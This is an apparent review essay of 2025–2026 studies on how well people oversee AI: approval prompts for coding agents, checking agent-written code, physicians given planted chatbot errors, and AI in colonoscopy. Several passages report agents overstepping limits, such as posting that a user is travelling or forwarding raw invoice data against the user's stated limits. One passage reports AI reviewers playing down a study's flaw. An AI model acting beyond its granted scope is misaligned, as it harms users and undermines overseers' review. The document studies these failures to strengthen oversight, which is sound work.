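Reducing the number of prompts, which might be expected to relieve fatigue, did not help people refuse inappropriate actions in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group reviewed all 18 actions, and another reviewed only 10, including all seven that overreached. The first group approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and the second 46.1%.

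A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group stopped 40% of overreach, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action.

Eighteen prompts are too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic's testers may have felt after 50. Some of the extra actions were also helpful, and most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan's participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and more than a third of the actions overreached. In a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which assumes that every prompt makes the next approval more likely, reducing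 the number of prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the important ones.

Even a fresh and attentive reader may be unable to judge a command from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", which normally deletes files that the computer can rebuild. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of their two examples it erases the source code and its history. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval of everything, without a classifier. In 31, the prompt lacked the information users needed to decide.

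Wu and colleagues' system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, records what it changes, and gives that record to an AI approver. Of 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool hid harmful behavior, 7.8% ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under each of the six existing systems they tested. The approver blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. A person could use the same record, though Wu and colleagues did not test that.

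Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the effect of giving human reviewers better evidence. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file came from. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four types of prompt, judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

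| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

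Reviewers with the linked evidence were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, with a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for those who saw a short description, so they were not just refusing more of everything. Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. The further gain from linking them could be chance, since the adjusted estimate ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The study was exploratory, and unsafe requests were far more common in it than in ordinary work.

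The better prompts took twice as long to answer as the short ones. Answering fifty a day would take about 28 minutes instead of 14, and few developers would accept that. Answering five would take less than three minutes. Cutting the number of prompts may therefore help mainly by giving developers time to read the rest.

### Approving a plan or a scope

When users approve a whole plan instead of each command, they see the agent's aim more clearly but don't see the commands that will carry it out. If the plan is to "remove unused branches", the damage depends on which branches the command matches. Showing people every step afterwards doesn't reliably solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's detailed log of steps missed small errors that had large effects.

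*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that every method now in commercial use for reducing approval prompts either lets more actions run unchecked or relies on a correctly configured sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a command can reach. A developer can approve a plan without leaving its commands unchecked if a classifier judges them. Claude Code already offers this combination by letting users approve a plan and continue in auto mode. The user can judge whether the agent has understood the task, and the classifier can check for commands that delete too much.

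The best evidence for setting an agent's limits in advance comes from Yang and colleagues' reruns. They had the three agents repeat all the tasks with the permitted scope stated in each request, and none of the 384 runs produced an out-of-scope action. However, the researchers took those statements from the answer key. A real user would have to think of the right limits before knowing what the agent might do, and would sometimes forget one.

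### Planting fake commands

Employers could also use the method from Anthropic's experiment to train developers. The software would occasionally show a fake dangerous command in an approval prompt. Approving it would run nothing, and the developer would then see what the command would have done.

Ghanem argues for planting errors to keep reviewers alert but reports no trial with coding agents. Anthropic's testers each saw only one planted command, so the results don't show whether someone who approves the first would catch a second. A trial could give one group of developers a planted command every week for a month, with feedback, and then show both groups a final planted command. About 105 developers in each group would be enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 30%. The trial should also count refusals of ordinary commands, in case the training only makes people refuse more.

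Raising developers' catch rate to 30% would add little to what the classifier already catches among clearly dangerous commands. Even if developers and the classifier missed commands independently, together they would catch about 92%. Planted commands might be more useful if judging them depended on knowing what the developer intended, such as a command to delete a colleague's files after a vague request to tidy up. The developer may know whose files those are when the classifier does not.

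## Programmers checking code an AI agent has written

A programmer who judges every permission prompt correctly can still end up with a program that does the wrong thing, so somebody has to check the finished code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and only 25% reported thoroughly reading every line of AI-written code before running it. All but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Anyone who uses these tools for long enough will probably do this at least once, so the survey doesn't show how often checks fail.

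Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured this in an experiment and traced where each check went wrong.

### Bugs that pass the tests

The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves intermediate programmers. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions for jobs such as billing members or merging overlapping class times. The researchers controlled whether the agent's code contained a defect. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a *silent defect*, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks.

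Participants could submit a function only after it passed the automatic checks. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing function, while only one of 12 fixed the function for class times. That function was supposed to merge classes that overlapped in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one from 9 to 10 and one from 10 to 11. A different set of six defects could easily have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

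### From a passing check to a repair

The table shows how many silent-defect tasks reached each stage of a successful check. After their first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had actually done. The last two columns show the tasks before and after that feedback separately.

| Stage | All 71 tasks | 36 before feedback | 35 after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked more than the software required | 65 | 33 | 32 |
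| Checked a risk relevant to the requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 | 10 | 18 |

The bottom row includes two defects that people fixed by other routes, such as reading and editing the code directly.

Nearly everyone tried to check the code, but in 23 tasks the checks were generic. For instance, people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five tasks they tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one. In another five the output in front of them revealed the defect, but they did not realise what it meant. In four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

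The billing function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. Here is what three tests would give, with made-up amounts:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

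The first test gives no information about refunds. The second test covers a real requirement, but the faulty code passes it too. Only the third test exposes the defect, and only to someone who knows that the total should be zero.

Choosing more relevant checks would have helped most. Of the 40 tasks with a relevant check, 26 ended in a repair. If people had made a relevant check in all 65 tasks where they looked further, and had repaired the same share, they would have repaired about 42. If they had made the same checks as before but never misread a result or made a mistake in a repair, they would have repaired 35.

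Some participants left the choice of tests to the agent. One asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. This can work, but the programmer needs to know which requirements the tests cover. For example, an agent that misinterprets how refunds should work may well write a test that expects the wrong total.

### Time, skill and feedback

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect and retesting the code after finding it. Time alone was also not enough to catch a defect, since participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the class-times function, which almost nobody fixed, and only 6.1 minutes on the billing function, which most people fixed.

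Programmers who rated themselves as more skilled fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but these rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who often hand work to an agent had apparently not learned to check it better.

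Participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects before feedback and 51.4% after it. They looked beyond the required checks no more often than before, but they chose more relevant tests and interpreted the results better. When they had produced evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks before feedback and 19 of 20 after. One participant said that failing a task that had seemed fine "made me think there might be a trap".

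Everyone received the feedback, so practice alone may explain part of the improvement. Participants may also have become more suspicious of correct code, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate to check this. Programmers at work rarely get such feedback within the hour. They may learn of a billing error, for example, only when a customer complains.

A visible failure may also make people more cautious. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person described becoming more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

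The researchers call this suggestive evidence that vigilance fades quickly, but the second figure comes from just six people. Fading vigilance also doesn't fully explain the result. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before that round's visible failure, so the six did far worse than people whom no recent failure had alerted. The gap between 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but with so few people, chance or the skill of those six could account for much of it.

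### Confidence as a guide

Programmers in this experiment mostly didn't know when their own checks were weak. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 silent-defect tasks that ended without a fix. Their average confidence was less than 0.3 points higher when they fixed the defect than when they didn't, and the feedback barely changed it.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. Sixteen participants fixed only one of the two silent defects, and on average they rated their checking 0.9 points more thorough for that one. But people use such scales differently, so a manager could not compare one programmer's 4 with another's. A manager would learn more by asking which requirements the programmer tested, and with what inputs, than from either rating.

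Programmers are also overconfident about much smaller pieces of code. An *assertion* is a line that states what must be true of a program's result, and the computer reports an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people can review AI-written assertions instead of whole programs. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw up to ten short functions and judged whether an assertion about each function was correct. About half the assertions were wrong.

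The programmers recognised only 49% of the wrong assertions and mistakenly flagged 26% of the correct ones, a d′ of about 0.6. If only one assertion in ten were wrong, about 17% of their flags would point to a real error. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly.

One function in the study returned the values that two lists have in common, listing each value once. The wrong assertion for this function did not remove repeats. As with the refund, one well-chosen input shows the error. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the assertion required the answer 1, 1 and would have rejected the correct answer, 1. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

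Kaufman and colleagues asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging assertions. These developers often tried an input that might break the assertion, but usually only to confirm a suspicion. They also compared the assertion with the function's description, piece by piece. This works well when the assertion leaves out a condition, but less well when every condition seems to be there and the logic is subtly wrong. The developers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of 50 judgments, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

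Even an exact plain-English explanation of the assertion did not improve accuracy. Explanations that left out a condition led to worse judgments than exact ones, and made people more confident than no explanation did. Programmers who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted one spent 97 seconds. They had nothing to repair, so compared with the time difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, this one is better evidence that catching errors takes longer.

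Older OpenAI models wrote the assertions, and the researchers kept only functions for which they had both a correct assertion and a plausible wrong one. A current model would make fewer mistakes of this kind, though the remaining ones might be just as hard to spot. Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that more experienced programmers did better. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had a panel for running the code on their own inputs, which may have rewarded skill at designing tests.

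### The effort of checking

If good checks take time and thought, programmers who do many of them may tire. In an experiment by Fan, Liu and colleagues, described in the CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*, 60 people worked on three Python tasks. The researchers compared three ways of using the same AI model (suggestions inside the code, a chat window and structured prompts) with working without AI. With AI help, people had a lower immediate workload, worked faster and wrote correct programs more often.

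Fan and colleagues found that stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and that the burden of checking partly accounted for the rise. They measured that burden with an index of failed runs, time until the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switches. The review reports no effect sizes, so it is unclear how large these effects were. The study also covered only three tasks in one session, which is a poor guide to a working week.

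The index counts pauses as part of the burden of checking. But in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they did not. Some of the pausing was presumably careful reading, so a tool designed only to reduce the burden could also remove some of the thinking that helps programmers find defects.

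Programmers may not notice how much work the checking adds. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help raised developers' measured workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or the developer's experience. The paper attributes the increase to developers having to both understand the code and compare the AI's account of it with their own. Workload fell instead for Fan and colleagues' participants, possibly because they were completing programming tasks, where an AI can take over much of the writing.

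### Displaying what the agent did

An agent's log of its steps could help a reviewer decide where to look. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how to display such a log, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Their agent, Magentic-UI, mainly browses the web and answers questions, but coding agents also produce long logs.

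In the first study, people used the existing display, which lists every action with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the people noticed, and they still did not get the right answer.

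The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, and a short text linked its claims to screenshots. The third display, a specification, listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each display came with its own three tasks, so the ranking could partly reflect which tasks were easier.

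People who approved wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. This may explain why the flowchart did badly, since an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price from the right page. The specification directs attention to the result, and its list of assumptions can reveal, for example, that the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington state. But people took longest with the specification, and some found it hard to connect to what the agent had done.

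For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant step. Twelve new people judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one.

| | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they approved a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

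The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came from marking two fewer correct answers as wrong. The new interface probably helped people find errors faster, though with so few participants the data are also compatible with no gain in speed.

The rise in confidence is a problem because it was largest when people were wrong. The interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong. The researchers suspect that this contributed to the false confidence. The automatic checks in *Looks Fine to Me* could mislead in the same way, since a pass covered only part of what the code had to do. A display that marked each requirement as tested or untested would at least help programmers find the gaps.

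### Human gates in social science

One experiment with human checks had a much better result. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied a system of AI agents that carries out research in economics and related fields, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. They compared versions with and without human decisions, both using the same model. Three experts looked for critical flaws, such as invented references or conclusions that the data could not support. The system failed in 72 of 100 runs without human decisions and in 16 of 100 with them.

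The system stopped at three *gates*, where a person had to make a decision before it could continue:

- At the first gate, the person chose the research question before any results existed.
- At the second, the person reviewed the argument for treating the result as cause and effect, without having seen the final estimates.
- At the last, the person decided whether the study was fit to publish.

In one run, the agents tried to estimate how a health insurance scheme in rural China had affected inflammation, using city residents for comparison. This comparison is valid only if inflammation in the two groups would have changed in parallel without the scheme. A standard statistical test showed that the groups were already diverging before the scheme began. The AI reviewers at first played this down and suggested ways around it, but the person at the final review stage refused to approve the study.

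The person at that gate had a much easier job than a programmer facing a silent defect. The test had already exposed the problem and later rounds of AI review had identified it as serious, so the person had to recognise what the evidence meant and say no. Most of the failed checks in *Looks Fine to Me* went wrong earlier, before anyone had run a test that exposed the defect.

The gates also account for only part of the drop from 72% to 16%. The better system prepared data and ran its statistics with fixed, reproducible code, while the other let the AI write new code each time. Zhu and colleagues separated the effects of the two features in a smaller experiment, with 20 runs for each combination. The table gives the failure rates.

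| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

The gates cut failures from 52.5% to 32.5%, averaged over both kinds of code, but with so few runs this difference could be due to chance. Fixed code cut failures from 57.5% to 27.5%, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

The scoring also favoured the gates. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person refused to publish a flawed study, because the system had contained the error. This makes sense for a journal that wants to keep bad studies out, but a gatekeeper who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero. The paper does not report how many sound studies the gatekeepers turned down.

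The experts judged that 35 of the 100 runs with gates had no credible argument for cause and effect, yet only 16 runs counted as failures for any reason. Presumably, at least 19 of the 35 didn't count as failures because people had refused them at a gate. If people stopped exactly 19 runs, then 16 of the 81 studies that went forward were flawed, or about 20%, which is still far better than 72%. The experts were not supposed to know which system had produced a study, but a record that ended with a refusal would have revealed this.

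Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent at the gates or what they looked at, so the experiment cannot show which part of the arrangement helped. It may have helped that people had to commit themselves before they saw the results. A programmer could do something similar by writing one example for each requirement, with the expected answer, before opening the agent's code. For the billing function, the examples would include a refund. Writing them would take a few minutes per function, but a programmer who misread the requirements would write the wrong examples. A trial could use Dissanayake and colleagues' six tasks, have half the participants write examples first, and count both repaired defects and changes to code that was already correct.

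## Physicians given wrong advice by a chatbot

A physician who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis may not be able to check it as quickly as a programmer can run an agent's code. A test result may take days, and until then the physician has to rely on the patient's account, the examination and medical knowledge. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how physicians' diagnoses change when some of the chatbot's advice is wrong.

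### Planted errors in three of six cases

The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and for each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

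Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out the scoring before the trial began. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their top choice and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned a point, and the other answers earned up to two points each. A physician who settled on the wrong diagnosis could still score well for considering the right one. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

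| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the whole loss came from the three cases where the advice differed, the reasoning score dropped by about 23 raw points in those cases, and top-choice accuracy by about 29. Some of the loss may have come from the other cases, for instance if physicians who noticed one error then distrusted correct advice.

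NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% lost no points on the altered cases, those who consulted it lost an average of about 33 points on them.

Physicians who were offered wrong advice still chose the right diagnosis about six times in ten, assuming the altered cases were about as hard as the rest. This only approximates how often they caught the chatbot's errors, because some never read the advice and others may have made mistakes it didn't cause.

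### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Both groups had a chatbot, so the trial measures the harm of wrong advice compared with correct advice. It cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

Whether consulting a chatbot raises physicians' average score depends on how well they would have scored alone. If they would have scored 75%, right advice raised their score by about 10 points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 13, to about 62% on the altered cases. They would then gain on average from any chatbot that was wrong in fewer than 43% of cases. If they would have scored 83% alone, the chatbot would have to be wrong in fewer than about 8% of cases for them to gain.

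A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues compared physicians with and without a chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. So physicians can also fail by ignoring good advice or by not getting it from the chatbot. The cases were different from those in Pakistan, so the 74% cannot be used as the score for the missing group without a chatbot there.

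*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a study in which thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients. In some consultations, chosen at random, an assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, it ran in the background, where the doctor could not see it. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without having read it, and so separate bias from ordinary error.

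When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Most of this agreement would therefore have occurred without the suggestion, probably because the cases were misleading. The remaining 17 points may be due to automation bias, but the difference was not statistically significant.

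Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The test conditions favoured the assistant, since the researchers chose difficult cases and the doctors could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

The trial in Pakistan also doesn't show whether training helps, because all 44 physicians had been trained. Their 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from wrong advice, but untrained physicians might have done worse. The problem isn't specific to AI, since Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

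### A warning signal from three models

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to show physicians which recommendations to doubt, since doubting all of them would lose the benefit of the good ones. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time everyone's advice contained errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

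According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the follow-up, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so only two of the raters are independent of the adviser.

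Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 90, 85 and 35 average 70, so the light is red. Ratings of 100, 95 and 50 average about 82, so the light is orange even though one model's rating is only 50. Displaying the three ratings separately would let the physician see the disagreement.

Physicians with about 12 minutes per case cannot look up every claim in a recommendation. The red light helps them spend that time on the advice most likely to be wrong. If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 15 points in those cases, roughly two-thirds of the loss in the 2025 trial. The comparison is rough because the physicians and the chatbot were different. The physicians also saw both warnings together, so the accuracy figure may explain some of the gain.

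The light can also be wrong, and a physician who sees orange or green beside bad advice may check it less carefully than with no light at all. Similarly, radiologists reading mammograms have missed more cancers when an AI failed to mark them. Suppose a physician catches 60% of wrong recommendations without a light, 85% when the light is red and 40% when it is orange or green. The light then raises the overall catch rate only if it turns red for more than 44% of wrong recommendations.

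It probably did better than that in the trial, but planted errors are a fairly easy test. As with CriticGPT's planted bugs, the models were not checking their own mistakes, which they may be worse at detecting.

A red light beside good advice wastes the physician's time and may lead them to reject a correct diagnosis. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong. Far fewer would be wrong in a clinic, so a larger share of red lights would be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them.

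### Real patients and the PreA chatbot

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 111 specialists treating real patients at two hospitals in western China. The trial had 2,069 participants. Before the appointment, about two-thirds of them spent around three and a half minutes describing their problem to a chatbot called PreA, which wrote a report with the medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report before seeing the patient, which took 15 seconds on average. Consultations took 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it.

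Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists were copying PreA by training a classifier to tell the notes of 576 patients who had used PreA from those of 300 who had not. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of PreA notes found, was 0.57, about the same as tossing a coin for each note. The two groups' notes also did not differ significantly in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments.

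This is good evidence that specialists were not pasting PreA's text into their notes, but the trial's design made that difficult. The report appeared on the patient's phone to prevent direct copying, so a specialist who wanted PreA's wording would have had to type it out during a three-minute consultation. Other hospitals could easily adopt the same precaution.

Specialists can also follow a suggestion without copying its words. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. The specialists' recorded diagnosis agreed with PreA's in 66.7% of the cases that the researchers compared and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. The rest of the notes had no diagnosis to compare, so when specialists did record one, it matched PreA's at least 92% of the time.

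PreA may simply have been right most of the time, and the researchers counted a match whenever a diagnosis was among the acceptable alternatives. They did not run PreA silently for the comparison group, as the Spanish researchers did with their assistant, so nobody knows how often specialists would have agreed with a report they had not read. The classifier would probably not detect it if specialists had adopted a wrong diagnosis in, say, one case in fifty.

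The trial gives no catch rate because it contained no planted errors and experts did not establish the correct diagnosis for each patient. Deliberately giving doctors wrong advice about real patients would be dangerous, so to measure a catch rate in ordinary practice, experts would have to find the chatbot's natural errors and check what the doctors did about them.

The studies also put physicians in very different situations:

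| | Trials in Pakistan | Spanish simulation | PreA trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Written cases | AI-simulated, by voice | Real |
| Wrong advice | Planted in up to half the cases | The assistant's own errors | PreA's own errors, not counted |
| Could the doctor question the patient? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could a mistake harm a patient? | No | No | Yes |

Physicians should find it easier to catch a chatbot's errors in a clinic than in a written case, where they have the same facts as the chatbot. In a clinic, they can ask the patient something the chatbot did not, or notice that the patient looks ill. They presumably also take more care when a mistake could hurt someone.

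Other conditions in a clinic make errors harder to catch. The specialists in China had about a quarter as much time per case as the physicians in Pakistan. Advice is also likely to be wrong in far fewer than half of cases, and people check less closely when a system is usually right. The trials in Pakistan are strong evidence that a plausible error can mislead trained physicians, but it is unclear whether this happens more or less often in practice than it did in the trials.

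### Colonoscopy without the AI

Physicians need good enough judgment of their own to recognise wrong advice. Regular use of AI might weaken that judgment, just as Bainbridge feared that plant operators would lose skills they no longer practised.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, a random schedule determined which days the software was on.

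The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who averaged 27.6 years' experience, performed both sets. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 10.5.

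The schedule randomised days only after the software arrived, so the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed to the fall in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

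Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy (0.062 before and 0.063 after). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. If the loss was real, it was probably in detecting less advanced growths.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. If the software was responsible, the doctors had more likely got used to its marks and searched less actively without them. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but the study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out.

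A later trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
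|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. They seemed to keep some of the gain afterwards, but the remaining gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors. So these doctors apparently neither lost skill nor learned from the software.

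The Norwegian result weakens the case for a general loss of skill but doesn't refute the Polish result. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Their results don't rule out a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial counted only growths of at least 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

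Neither study tested diagnosis with a chatbot. In the summer of 2026, Sánchez searched four databases for studies of how physicians perform unassisted after exposure to AI, and found only the Polish study.

### How lost skill would weaken review

A centre that always used the AI could still detect more adenomas than before, even if its doctors got worse at finding them on their own. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points. That is more than the 6.0 points by which doctors' detection without AI fell.

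But the doctors also have to find what the software misses, which takes the ability that appeared to decline in Poland. A physician checking a chatbot would likewise need the skill to catch its errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A physician who catches 60% of the errors misses 20. If years of relying on the chatbot reduce the catch rate to 40%, the physician misses 30. To bring that back down to 20, the chatbot would have to make about 33 errors instead of 50.

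A hospital might not notice its physicians losing their independent judgment, because the combined results of physicians and chatbot would look good as long as the chatbot was usually right. Physicians trained with the chatbot might never develop that judgment, and the hospital would have no earlier record of their work without it for comparison.

Sánchez suggests that departments periodically measure how well doctors perform without AI, and that physicians list possible diagnoses themselves before consulting it. Neither practice has been shown to preserve skill. To reliably detect a drop in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need data from about 820 unassisted colonoscopies before AI was introduced and another 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each over the whole study, so a hospital could check a department this way but not an individual doctor.

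## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Researchers can measure both kinds of reviewer error on real patients in screening mammography, because the radiologist sees the same image as the AI, and biopsies and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. Two well-known studies seem to disagree. In a laboratory experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found more cancers while doing far less reading.

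### Wrong suggestions in the laboratory

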